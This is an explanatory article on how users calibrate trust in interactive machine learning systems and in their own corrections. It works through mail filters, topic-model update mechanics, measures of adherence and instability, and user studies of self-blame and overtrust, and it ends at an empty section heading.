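# Trust and overtrust in interactive machine learning: when users trust the model too much or themselves too little

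## The correction loop, and the two judgements it asks of a user

In interactive machine learning, a person builds or adjusts a model by repeatedly inspecting its output, correcting it, and seeing the model change. The person usually knows the subject matter but not the algorithm, such as a biochemist grouping proteins or someone sorting their own mail. After a correction, the model may do what the user wanted, ignore the correction, or change something else, and the user then has to decide whether the model or the correction was wrong. Users who trust the model too much, or themselves too little, leave its mistakes uncorrected, while those who trust it too little make correct output wrong.

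Fails and Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into research on human-computer interaction in 2003 with Crayons, a program in which people with no training in machine learning brushed over an image to mark foreground and background. After each round of strokes, Crayons updated its division of the image, and users brushed over the areas it still had wrong. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues contrast this with the older practice, in which specialists retrain a model between meetings with the people who need it and may return with a drastically different one. Interactive updates are immediate, affect one aspect of the model, and change it only slightly, so people without expertise can steer the model by trial and error.

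A junk-mail filter illustrates the whole loop. According to Mozilla's *Thunderbird and Junk / Spam Messages*, the filter in the e-mail program Thunderbird combines the user's past markings with a Bayes algorithm, which estimates from earlier examples how likely a new message is to be junk. The filter moves a message to the junk folder (output). The user looks through the folder (inspection), finds a letter from the bank and marks it "not junk" (correction). The filter adds the letter to its training data (update), and the next day the user looks through the folder again. Mozilla advises people to mark good messages as well as bad ones, and warns that the filter may not catch a message that the user has previously marked as junk.

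In a support-forum thread, *Messages marked as "not junk" revert to "junk"*, one user reported that the messages changed back quickly, and kept doing so after the user had added the senders to the address book. The filter might be faulty, a setting might be wrong, or the user might have trained the filter badly, for instance by marking too few good messages. What the user sees is consistent with all three explanations. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that users can try a correction and watch its effect, but can reconstruct the model's logic only approximately from changes in its behaviour.

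Sometimes the user is at fault. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who was training a program called Wekinator to recognise her bowing gestures. While trying to get the recogniser to work, she found that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. She would have missed this if she had attributed every failure to the software.

Each turn of the loop requires the user to judge both the model and themselves, but nothing in the loop ensures that they judge either well. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the loop as a metaphor for joint decisions by people and machines, grants that interactive machine learning contains a genuine loop, but adds that its purpose is learning, not oversight. A user can correct a filter for months without seriously checking it.

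### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The owner of the mail filter is vulnerable because a letter may go unread.

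Trust is an attitude. Lee and See place it in a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or handing it the decision. The distinction matters because trust and reliance don't always match. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, while someone with four hundred messages a day may rely on a filter they think is poor.

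Self-confidence, the user's belief that their own answer or correction is right, also affects reliance. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, citing experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1994.

Calibration is the match between a belief about accuracy and the true accuracy. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system's performance warrants, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. This sense of distrust is narrower than the everyday one, since it excludes justified suspicion of a bad filter. Users can also overestimate or underestimate their own accuracy. Lee and See also ask how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, a property they call temporal specificity. This matters especially here because the model changes with every round. A user whose trust was right on Monday can be overtrusting by Friday if the model has got worse and their trust has stayed the same.

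Trusting the model too much and trusting oneself too little are different errors, but they can lead a user to do the same thing. Suppose a user sorts 90% of a certain kind of message correctly, the filter sorts 80% correctly, and the user sides with whichever they believe is right more often. The user rightly corrects the filter on one message, but the updated filter still sorts it wrongly.

| | Believes the filter is right 80% of the time (true) | Believes the filter is right 95% of the time (overtrust) |
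|---|---|---|
| Believes own answers are right 90% of the time (true) | Keeps the correction | Drops the correction, thinking the filter hardly ever errs |
| Believes own answers are right 70% of the time (too little self-confidence) | Drops the correction, thinking "I am the likelier one to be wrong" | Drops the correction, for both reasons |

Three of the four cells end with the user accepting a wrong output, so an onlooker could not tell which of the three applied. The term "automation bias", for the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, does not identify the cause either. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, trace uncritical acceptance to users' lack of confidence or to their impression that the system is more intelligent than they are. The cause matters because the user at the top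 right needs to learn how often the filter fails, while the user at the bottom left already knows that and needs evidence about their own record. Rejecting a right output can likewise come from distrust of the model or from overconfidence in oneself.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested a similar scheme. Their 94 participants guessed whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, stated their confidence, saw a model's prediction and decided again. The researchers scored self-confidence using expected calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If someone gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group, the gaps are 30 points and zero, and the error is 15 points.

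Participants with larger errors accepted more of the model's wrong predictions (a correlation of 0.34) and rejected more of its right ones (0.40). This is consistent with the table but doesn't prove it, because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer that matched wrong advice, even when the participant had been wrong from the start. People who were bad at guessing incomes could therefore score poorly on both measures.

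### How researchers measure them

Most studies of trust in AI use a questionnaire. The most popular one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general, has seven positive statements about a system and five negative ones, which they treated as two ends of one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The positive and negative statements formed two separate factors rather than one scale, so a researcher who averages all twelve answers is mixing trust with wariness, which may not be its opposite. *Beyond AI Literacy*, a 2026 review of such measures, reports that scores on a three-item trust scale changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it.

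Trust questionnaires don't measure the system's actual performance, so a rating of six out of seven can be fair for one filter and overtrust for another. Ratings also don't predict behaviour very closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-rated reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

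A researcher can instead ask people how often the system is right and measure calibration directly by comparing their estimates with its actual accuracy. But the result depends on whether that accuracy is calculated over all cases or only those the person has seen. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, made both comparisons after showing 418 people in the UK fifteen outputs each from a skin-lesion classifier. Someone who sees a batch with unusually many errors can judge that batch correctly and still misjudge the system. The participants also had trouble separating accuracy from trust and trustworthiness when they rated individual cases, which suggests that an "accuracy estimate" is partly a general impression expressed as a number. When Honeycutt and colleagues held a system's accuracy constant, people's impressions of it still changed. Participants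 in an image task thought it was getting worse, while those in a text task thought it was getting better.

Even a user who knows that the model is wrong one time in five may have no idea which predictions are wrong.

Counting decisions addresses that gap. The overreliance rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the user accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right outputs that the user rejects. Both rates measure actions, and Scharowski and colleagues insist that a study that records only actions has not measured trust. The overreliance rate may also include cases where the model had no influence, because the user would have reached the same wrong answer alone.

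In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress the importance of the user's first answer. The first answer, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. When all three are wrong, the traditional scoring records overreliance. A stricter scoring excludes that case and measures how often users switch when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and how often they keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 had people answer before they saw the advice.

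Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, combined this record with ratings. In a series of 30 cases, medical doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw a simulated assistant's, made a final decision, learned the correct diagnosis, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Among cases where the doctor and the assistant initially disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. So a trust rating taken just before a decision does help predict that decision, despite the weaknesses of questionnaires.

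Earlier experiments that Ventura and colleagues review found that people overrely on advice less when they must commit to a judgement before seeing it, so asking for a first answer alters the behaviour it is meant to record. The correction loop partly avoids this problem because a correction is already a first answer. If the updated model still disagrees, an observer can see whether the user or the model then changes its answer. Outputs that the user never touched are harder to interpret, because the user may have checked them and agreed, or may not have looked.

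### Two users and one model

A hypothetical example shows how the rates work together. A model sorts 100 items into two categories, as a junk filter does, and gets 80 right. Two users then review the results. Rejecting an output moves the item to the other category, so it corrects a wrong output but makes a right one wrong.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 75 | 60 |
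| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Overreliance rate | 75% | 20% |
| Underreliance rate | about 6% | 25% |
| Wrong outputs fixed | 5 | 16 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 5 | 20 |
| Items correct at the end | 80 | 76 |

Neither user beats the model alone. A's five repairs and five mistakes cancel out, and B ends up with four more errors than someone who had accepted everything. Yet B is much the better judge, catching 16 of the 20 errors where A catches 5. B does worse because there are four right outputs for every wrong one, so a percentage point of underreliance causes as many errors as four points of overreliance. B could have beaten the model only by rejecting fewer than 16 of the right outputs.

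Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual vocabulary can contradict itself here. Suppose A spoils one more right output and finishes with 79 correct. A would now have done better by accepting everything, which looks like too little reliance. But 15 of A's 21 remaining errors are wrong outputs that A accepted, which looks like too much reliance.

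Guo and colleagues get out of this by separating how often a person follows the model from how well the person picks the occasions. A accepted 90 outputs. The best possible choice of 90 would have included all 80 right ones and left 90 items correct at the end, so A lost ten items by accepting too many and another ten by accepting the wrong ones. B accepted 64, and the best choice of 64 would have left 84 correct. B therefore lost sixteen items by accepting too few and eight by choosing badly. (The framework itself is less demanding: it considers only cases where person and model disagree, and its standard is a rational decision-maker with the information available, who would usually fall short of 100.)

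These figures don't show why A accepted fifteen wrong outputs. If A estimates the model's accuracy at 95%, overtrust is a likely cause. If A correctly estimates it at 80%, the next thing to examine is how much A trusts their own answers. In interactive machine learning, a user's mistakes may also affect later outputs, because the user's corrections go back to the model. The twenty correct outputs that B replaced with wrong answers become twenty wrong corrections, and Teso and colleagues warn that uninformed feedback of this sort can compromise the model.

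## Why a correction can produce a change the user did not expect

A mail filter shows users little more than how it classified each message, so it is hard to tell what a correction has changed. Topic models show more of their contents, which makes unexpected changes easier to study. A topic model is a statistical model that sorts unlabeled documents into themes, called topics, and shows each topic as a list of its most probable words. Renner (2020), in *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, fitted a model with ten topics to 9,178 complaints that people had sent to airlines on Twitter. One topic's list began "united, bag, bags, luggage, lost", and another's began "flight, usairways, delayed, hrs, hours". A user can remove "time" from the luggage list or add "suitcase" to it, then check the updated list to see whether the correction worked.

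### How the model assigns words to topics

The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It ignores word order, and the program infers the topic of each occurrence of a word using only the words in the documents. A common technique is Gibbs sampling. The program takes one occurrence, disregards its current topic and draws a new one at random, with probabilities that depend on the current topics of all the other occurrences. It repeats this for every occurrence in the collection, and makes many passes. Renner's program made 300 passes to build the first model and 30 more after each update.

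For an occurrence of word w in document d, Renner gives the probability of drawing topic t as proportional to:

(n(d,t) + α(d,t)) × (n(w,t) + β(w,t)) / (n(t) + Vβ(t))

In this formula, n(d,t) is the number of words in the document currently in the topic, n(w,t) is the number of times the word is in the topic across the whole collection, n(t) is the total number of words in the topic, and V is the vocabulary size. The priors α and β are small imaginary counts added to the real ones, which Renner set to 0.1 and 0.01 by default. The bracket on the left grows with the number of the document's other words already in the topic, and the fraction grows with the word's share of the topic.

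Suppose the word is "hours" and the complaint has eight other words, six in the delay topic and two in the luggage topic. Across the collection, "hours" belongs to the delay topic 50 times and to the luggage topic 5 times. If the two topics are the same size, the denominators cancel, so the delay topic gets a weight of 6.1 × 50.01, or about 305, and the luggage topic gets 2.1 × 5.01, or about 10.5. Between these two topics, the program will draw "delay" about 97% of the time.

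Each draw also changes the counts used in later draws, both for "hours" in other complaints and for the other words in this complaint. A change to one word can therefore spread to topics the user never looked at.

### How a correction changes the counts

Renner treats a correction as the repair of an error. The program first "forgets" part of what it has learned by cancelling some assignments and subtracting them from the counts. It then "injects" the user's knowledge by changing a prior, and resumes sampling.

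When a user adds the word "suitcase" to the luggage topic, the program cancels every assignment of "suitcase" to any other topic. It then raises the prior for "suitcase" in the luggage topic by the difference between the count of that topic's top word and the count of "suitcase". With such a large prior, sampling tends to put the cancelled occurrences in the luggage topic.

When a user removes "time" from the luggage topic, the program cancels the assignments of "time" to that topic, which brings the count to zero, and cuts the prior to 0.000001. Sampling will therefore hardly ever put the word back. But even a removal that works perfectly can make two changes the user did not request. Every occurrence of "time" has to belong to some topic, so the word turns up in others, and the next most probable word takes its place in the luggage list.

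When a user changes the word order by dragging one word above another, the program raises the lower word's prior by the difference between the two words' counts, without cancelling anything. In Renner's example, the upper word has a count of 10 and the lower word a count of 6, so the lower word's prior goes up from 0.01 to 4.01. Renner describes this as pushing the lower word ahead, but the two words are now tied at 10.01 (6 + 4.01 for the lower word and 10 + 0.01 for the upper).

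The correction only brings the moved word into a tie. Renner does not comment on this, but it would help explain why reordering often fails. The larger prior makes the word's occurrences in other topics more likely to move to this one, and a single move would put the word ahead. If there are few such occurrences, or they are in documents with hardly any other words from this topic, the word may stay tied or fall behind. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and a simple test would be to raise the prior by slightly more than the difference.

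Adding a word produces the same tie, this time with the topic's top word, but it usually works. One likely reason is that the program has just released the word's occurrences from the other topics. Another is that the user only wants the word somewhere in the list, while someone who reorders words wants a particular position. Renner explains the trouble with reordering more generally, saying that the model is probabilistic and can override a correction the documents do not support.

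The remaining operations use the same mechanisms. Removing a document from a topic cancels the assignments of its words and reduces α instead of β, which changes the left-hand bracket of the formula. Merging two topics reassigns every word in one to the other. To split a topic or create a new one, the user picks a few seed words, and the program gives each a prior of 100 in the new topic. Deleting a topic cancels all its assignments, and adding a word to the "stop words" removes it from the vocabulary.

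### Adherence and instability

A correction can go wrong by doing too little of what the user wanted or by changing other things as well. Researchers measure these two problems separately.

Adherence is how fully the updated model carries out the correction. For a word that the user adds, removes or moves, it is:

adherence = actual change in rank / requested change in rank

Suppose a user moves a word up two places, from eighth to sixth, and after the update it is ninth. The word has fallen one place instead of rising two, so adherence is −0.5. A score of 1 means the word landed exactly where the user put it, 0 means it did not move, and a score above 1 means it moved past that position. When a user creates a topic, adherence is the share of the seed words that appear in it.

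Instability is how much the model changes in places the user did not touch. Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Digging into User Control*, compare the top 20 words of each untouched topic before and after the update:

instability = average over untouched topics of (1 − shared words / 20)

For example, a user might edit one of ten topics. Among the other nine, one loses six of its 20 words, another loses three, and seven keep all of theirs. The fractions of words lost are 0.3, 0.15 and seven zeros, which average 0.05. This measure leaves out some changes a user might notice, such as words that change places within the top 20 or new words in the edited topic that the user did not request.

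Some changes that appear after a correction are not caused by it. Crisan and Correll (2021) point out in *User Ex Machina* that topic models involve chance, and that two runs on the same documents can give substantially different results. When sampling resumes after a correction, some words would probably have moved anyway. A user who sees a word disappear straight after making a correction cannot tell whether the correction caused it.

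### Balancing the user against the data

The obvious remedy is to make the model apply the user's corrections. In *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019) tested how fully models can do this by simulating corrections to models of 7,000 *Guardian* news articles, 500 from each of 14 categories. One simulated user made random corrections, while the other, a "good user", knew the true categories and tried to focus mixed topics on their main one. The researchers repeated each type of correction 100 times for each user and system.

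Two of the three systems used the informed priors described above. One combined them with Gibbs sampling and the other with variational inference, which fits an approximation to the model by optimisation instead of drawing topics at random. The third system used Gibbs sampling with constraints, which penalise assignments that go against the correction and leave the priors unchanged.

Informed priors gave the user more control than constraints did. When the good user added a word, average adherence was 0.98 with either form of informed priors and 0.86 with constraints. All three systems removed words almost perfectly. All three reordered words poorly, with adherence of 0.56 for informed priors with Gibbs sampling, 0.44 for informed priors with variational inference and 0.19 for constraints.

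One of Kumar and colleagues' examples shows where the difference comes from. A user wants to add "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranks 1,035th. It rises to 631st with constraints and to first with informed priors. If the user wanted first place, those results score 0.39 and 1. Constraints can only redirect existing occurrences, and "injustice" is so rare in the articles that moving every occurrence into the law topic would not lift it any further. Informed priors add as many imaginary occurrences as needed. The user gets what they wanted, but the list meant to describe the articles now begins with a word they seldom use.

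High adherence therefore doesn't show that a correction was sensible. When the random user created topics from unrelated words, adherence was 0.98 and 1.0 with informed priors but only 0.08 with constraints. A user of the constrained system would have seen the correction fail and could have learned something useful about the documents from the failure.

Constraints also produced better topics, although the evidence is weaker. Kumar and colleagues measured coherence, which reflects how often a topic's top words occur together in Wikipedia. Constraints had the best average coherence for five of the seven types of correction, but the averages differed by less than 0.001, and results usually varied more than that between runs. Creating a topic reduced coherence in all three systems, even when the good user did it.

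Smith-Renner and colleagues then had people spend about half an hour reorganising the airline complaints with versions of the same three systems. The figures below are averages for the 95 participants whose data the researchers kept.

| | Informed priors, Gibbs sampling | Constraints, Gibbs sampling | Informed priors, variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence, all corrections | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
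| Adherence, adding a word | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Adherence, reordering | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Instability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seconds per update | 15.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| Final coherence, × 1,000 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

With real users, constraints kept their advantage in control but not in quality, where they scored slightly below informed priors with Gibbs sampling. In a model with ten topics, an instability of 0.12 means that correcting one topic replaces about 22 of the 180 words displayed in the other nine. With variational inference, a correction replaces about five, perhaps because that method does not draw topics at random and the researchers ran fewer rounds of it after each correction. But variational inference had the slowest updates and the least coherent topics.

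No choice of method or setting removes the conflict, because the lists have to reflect both the user's wishes and the documents. If a designer fixed the lists exactly as the user left them, the lists would stop describing the collection. A designer also could not freeze everything else, since the word occurrences that leave one topic have to go to another. Deleting a topic and adding a stop word are always carried out exactly, with a score of 1 by definition, but both can still disturb the rest of the model.

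The size of a correction also doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. Crisan and Correll simulated user actions at several stages of topic modelling, from preparing the text to adjusting the finished model. Some actions barely affected the model's performance, while others changed it substantially. Changes to how the text was prepared had the largest effects, but these did not always show up in the visual summaries a user would look at, so a user might not notice how much the model had changed. In 2023, Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues' *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* still listed the difficulty of tracking changes among the field's open problems.

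### When a better model breaks what the user has learned

Other kinds of models have the same problem, because correcting one case usually changes quantities that many cases share. Renner also studied an e-mail classifier that used naive Bayes. Naive Bayes scores each category by multiplying the category's overall frequency by the frequency of each of the message's words in that category. Adding a corrected message to the training data therefore gives all its words more weight in the right category.

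Suppose "account" makes up 40 of every 10,000 words in a user's junk mail and 4 of the 10,000 words in their good mail, so it is ten times as frequent in junk. The user then marks a 100-word letter from the bank, which contains "account" once, as "not junk". The word is still about eight times as frequent in junk, so the next letter from the bank may also go to the junk folder. The correction also slightly lowers the junk score of every fraudulent message that contains "account", and one that was close to the threshold may now reach the inbox. The filter has worked as designed, but the user sees a failed correction and a new mistake elsewhere.

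Renner gives another example, about house prices. If a user tells a pricing model to disregard lot size, the model may still give it some weight, because its predictions would be much less accurate without it. Other features may also gain influence, such as floor area, which tends to increase with lot size and could partly substitute for it.

Even an update that improves a model can leave its user worse off. People who work with a model learn where it tends to fail and check it there. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines an update as compatible with the user's earlier experience if it avoids new errors where the old model was right. The workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment in which people made 150 decisions with advice from a classifier. Halfway through, the researchers replaced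 the classifier, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. Compatible updates improved the joint performance of person and classifier, while incompatible ones reduced it.

A hypothetical filter sorts 80 of 100 messages correctly, and all 20 errors are newsletters. The user has noticed this and checks every newsletter, so all 100 messages end up in the right place. After an update, the filter sorts 85 correctly, but its 15 errors are now letters from the bank, which the user has learned to accept without checking. Until the user notices, only 85 messages end up in the right place. If the 15 errors had still been newsletters, the user would have caught them all.

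In the experiment, performance stabilized again once people had adjusted to the new classifier. But they had 75 decisions to learn each version, whereas an interactive model changes after every correction.

Ordinary retraining does not prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose penalising new errors more heavily during training, which makes updates more compatible but can reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy when the penalty is tailored to each user, although in one of its tests each "user" was a group of records, such as those of husbands or unmarried people.

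A new version of a large language model can also get questions wrong that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip. In one of their examples, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one answered "howler monkey". They compared successive versions of several small open models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. The older model's confidence only partly predicted which answers would flip. None of the other warning signs they tried worked best for every task and update, and a user relying on intuition would probably do no better.

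Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. Adding training data can reduce a model's accuracy, and presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the details of a second patient, who is identical in every relevant respect, and gets a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the doctor has to weigh their own judgement against a system that has given conflicting diagnoses.

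## How users explain a surprise, by faulting the model or themselves

When a correction has an unexpected result, the user has to notice what changed, work out whether the correction caused it, and decide whether the correction or the model was wrong. *Closing the Loop* (Smith, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a small study of topic modelling, reported that some users lacked confidence and blamed themselves. The paper later became a chapter of Renner's dissertation (Smith, Renner and Smith-Renner are the same researcher).

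### Twelve people and ten topics

Smith and colleagues recruited twelve people through campus mailing lists. Five had a background in human-computer interaction. Nine of the twelve had never used a topic model, and the other three had limited experience. After practising on news articles, the participants looked through the airline complaints and spent up to 20 minutes reorganising a ten-topic model of them. They thought aloud as they worked and answered interview questions afterwards. Their corrections took effect only when they pressed "save", and they could not undo a save.

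Updates took less than a second, but participants had trouble remembering what the model had looked like before. They rated their ability to remember this at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and four of the twelve said that keeping track of changes was the most frustrating part of the task. One of them, P5, did not realise at first that the model changed at all. Another, P9, remembered being satisfied with a topic but could no longer say what was different about it, which makes it hard to judge whether a correction failed.

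Eight participants noticed changes they had not requested. Two liked them, three were neutral and three disliked them. P6 removed some words and thought the replacements improved the model. P4 saw similar replacements but had not paid enough attention to tell whether they helped. P9 was unhappy that a good topic had changed. Five participants noticed that reordering words was unreliable, and P8 complained that a word they had moved "just goes back up".

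Smith and colleagues were surprised to find no distrust, because users in Renner's earlier work had distrusted an e-mail classifier that made obvious mistakes. They concluded that participants perhaps trusted the system too much or had too little confidence in themselves, and quoted three of them. A word in one topic confused P10, who said, "if the system coughed it up, there must be a reason for it". P7 did not feel comfortable removing a document from a topic. P5 added several words, saw them go to the top of the list, and objected that the system should not always give added words more importance, "because I could be wrong!" In their discussion, the researchers add that users with limited confidence blamed themselves for poor corrections when a change did not happen as expected.

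### What the three remarks can support

P10 was puzzled by the model's own output, P7 was reluctant to make a correction, and P5's corrections had worked, so none of the three remarks is about a failed correction. Only P4 and P8 are quoted on failed corrections, and both described what the system had done without blaming themselves. The claim about self-blame may rest on what other participants said, but the study quotes no example.

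P5's remark could even be a sign of good judgement. P5 suggested that the words might be high on the list because the algorithm rated them as important, or because P5 had added them. The second explanation was correct, since the program is designed to move added words up the list. The objection was also reasonable, because when a system always applies users' changes, a topic's list can begin with a word that rarely appears in its documents, as happened with "injustice" in Kumar and colleagues' simulations. P5 had only just seen the complaints and had no special knowledge of them, so "I could be wrong" may have been accurate.

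P10 was right that the word was there for a reason, because something in the documents or the random sampling had put it there. But P10 may have wrongly inferred that the word belonged there. Even so, P10 was one of the more careful participants, and one trusting remark does not outweigh that. P10 read through all the words after an update to confirm that a requested change had happened, and tested ideas by adding a word, looking for it in the topic's documents, and withdrawing it if it did not appear.

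In *The Human Touch*, an earlier study by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2017), people removed documents from about two thirds of the topics they edited. In the 2018 study, only three of the twelve participants removed any, and the researchers suggested that a lack of trust or confidence might explain the difference. But in a larger study by Smith-Renner and colleagues in 2020, removing documents was the most common correction, at eight per person. Unlike the 2018 participants, those in 2020 could undo their corrections. One person in 2018 never saved anything for fear of having to start again. People in that study may have been reluctant to remove documents because they could not reverse a mistake, which would be sensible however confident they were.

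Smith and colleagues also suggest that instability and limited control did not trouble users because they trusted the system or lacked confidence in themselves. But three participants disliked the instability, and seven expressed frustration over control. P4's inattention suggests a third explanation for those who were not bothered. The participants were sorting other people's complaints for an imaginary assignment, so they had little reason to care about an odd word.

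### Three systems that obeyed to different degrees

The 2020 study gave a better test because its three systems differed in how fully they carried out corrections. Smith-Renner and colleagues recruited 100 people through the freelancing site Upwork, randomly assigned each to one system, and asked them to organise the airline complaints for an imaginary travel blog. The analysis covers 95 of them. The table shows each system's measured behaviour and participants' average ratings, from 1 to 7, of whether the tool made the changes they asked for and whether it made unexpected ones.

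| | Informed priors, Gibbs sampling | Constraints, Gibbs sampling | Informed priors, variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured adherence | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| "Made the changes I asked it to make" | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Measured instability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| "Made unexpected changes" | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Average time on the task, in minutes | 32.8 | 31.0 | 34.5 |

Participants noticed low adherence, especially when it affected single words. Users of the constrained system rated it 4.6 for adding words, while users of the other two systems rated theirs 6.1 and 6.5. For reordering, the constrained system got 2.9 and the other two got 4.9 and 5.2.

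Users did not notice every failure. When someone created a topic from seed words, the constrained system put only 53% of those words in the new topic, while the other two systems included them all. Yet users rated this operation about the same in all three systems, at around 6. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to tell a perfect result from one that is good enough. This comes closer to overtrust than anything in the 2018 remarks, because users gave a poor result a high rating. But users created only about one topic for every two participants, and some may have been satisfied with a sensible topic that left out half their words.

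Instability was harder to notice. The system with variational inference changed about a quarter as many words in untouched topics as the others did, and its users reported fewer unexpected changes. But answers varied so much within each group that this difference in reports was not statistically significant. The interface may be partly responsible, because it displayed 20 words for the selected topic and only three for each of the others. Most changes elsewhere were out of sight until the user opened the topic, and users who didn't object to changes they hadn't seen were not necessarily trusting the model. When the researchers asked what had been unexpected, 35 participants mentioned a lack of control, 22 slowness and only 12 instability.

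Participants who did notice instability reacted to it differently. One had not expected the word list to update after they added a word, but thought it was "cool". Another removed a word, saw it in a later topic and wrote "bad ml!" (short for machine learning). Removed words normally move to other topics, so the user's own correction may have caused the reappearance, and the user may have been too quick to blame the model.

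Users could be just as mistaken when they blamed themselves. A user of the constrained system wrote that reordering "would not work with me", which doesn't specify who was at fault. Reordering had an average adherence of 0.06 in that system, so the system was more likely at fault. Users of all three systems also had imperfect memories of what they had done, and someone who has forgotten making a correction cannot trace a surprise back to it. The survey asked about nine kinds of correction, and the typical participant was wrong about two of them, either reporting one they had not used or forgetting one they had. The five people whom the researchers excluded had made more than five such mistakes.

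If failed corrections made people doubt themselves, users of the constrained system should have been less confident in their corrections. Confidence and trust did not differ significantly between the systems. Across all participants, confidence averaged 5.4 out of 7 and trust 5.3. This is only weak evidence against widespread self-blame, because each group had just over 30 people, and participants answered a single question about confidence at the end, which would have missed a brief loss of confidence after a failed correction.

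Steady trust in the system that followed corrections least closely also does not show that its users trusted it too much. Users were asked whether they trusted the tool to "update the organization of tweets well". A system can fail to apply some corrections and still organise the tweets well, and the constrained system's final topics were nearly as coherent as the best system's.

Users of the constrained system also spent the least time on the task. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that they may have given up because the system seemed to ignore their input. However, all participants were asked to spend 30 minutes, and this group came closest, with an average of 31. The group also made fewer corrections, averaging 27 against 33 and 37 in the other groups, but the difference was not significant.

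### Whether users were wrong to think they had improved the model

At the end of the 2020 study, 98% of participants thought their model was better than the one they had started with, but its coherence score had risen for only 42% of them. Participants seem to have made a large error of judgement, but it may not have been about the model, because they were judging the combined result of their own corrections and the model's updates.

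People can be just as pleased with their edits when no model responds to them. In an online experiment by Lee and colleagues, 90 people each edited three topics drawn from *New York Times* articles, but the edits changed only what was on the screen. Participants' average rating for the clarity of the topic words still rose from 3.6 to 4.4 out of 5, and their ratings of the documents rose by a similar amount. So if the 98% were mistaken, some of them may have been too confident in their own work, the opposite of the problem the 2018 study suggested.

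They may not have been mistaken, because coherence only weakly predicts what people value in a topic. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between a topic's coherence and people's ratings of its clarity. In a separate experiment, Renner found a correlation of 0.32 between coherence and people's confidence in the labels they had written for topics. Coherence therefore accounts for about a tenth or less of the variation in these judgements.

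The score can also fall after a useful correction. About half the participants in 2020 named merging as the most useful operation, and one explained that several topics had meant the same thing. Suppose a model has two nearly identical topics with a coherence of 0.04 each and a third with 0.01, for an average of 0.03. If the user merges the duplicates and the merged topic still scores 0.04, the average falls to 0.025, although the model is now better organised. Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation, noting that the measure uses only top words and averages over all topics, while users may care about the model as a whole or about a few topics.

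The 42% also has no baseline, because the study had no group whose models kept running untouched. Some words change places whenever sampling resumes, so coherence would have risen for some models and fallen for others even without corrections. The study therefore cannot show whether the participants did worse than chance. In the 2018 study, average coherence rose slightly, from 0.024 to 0.027.

### Self-blame in other settings

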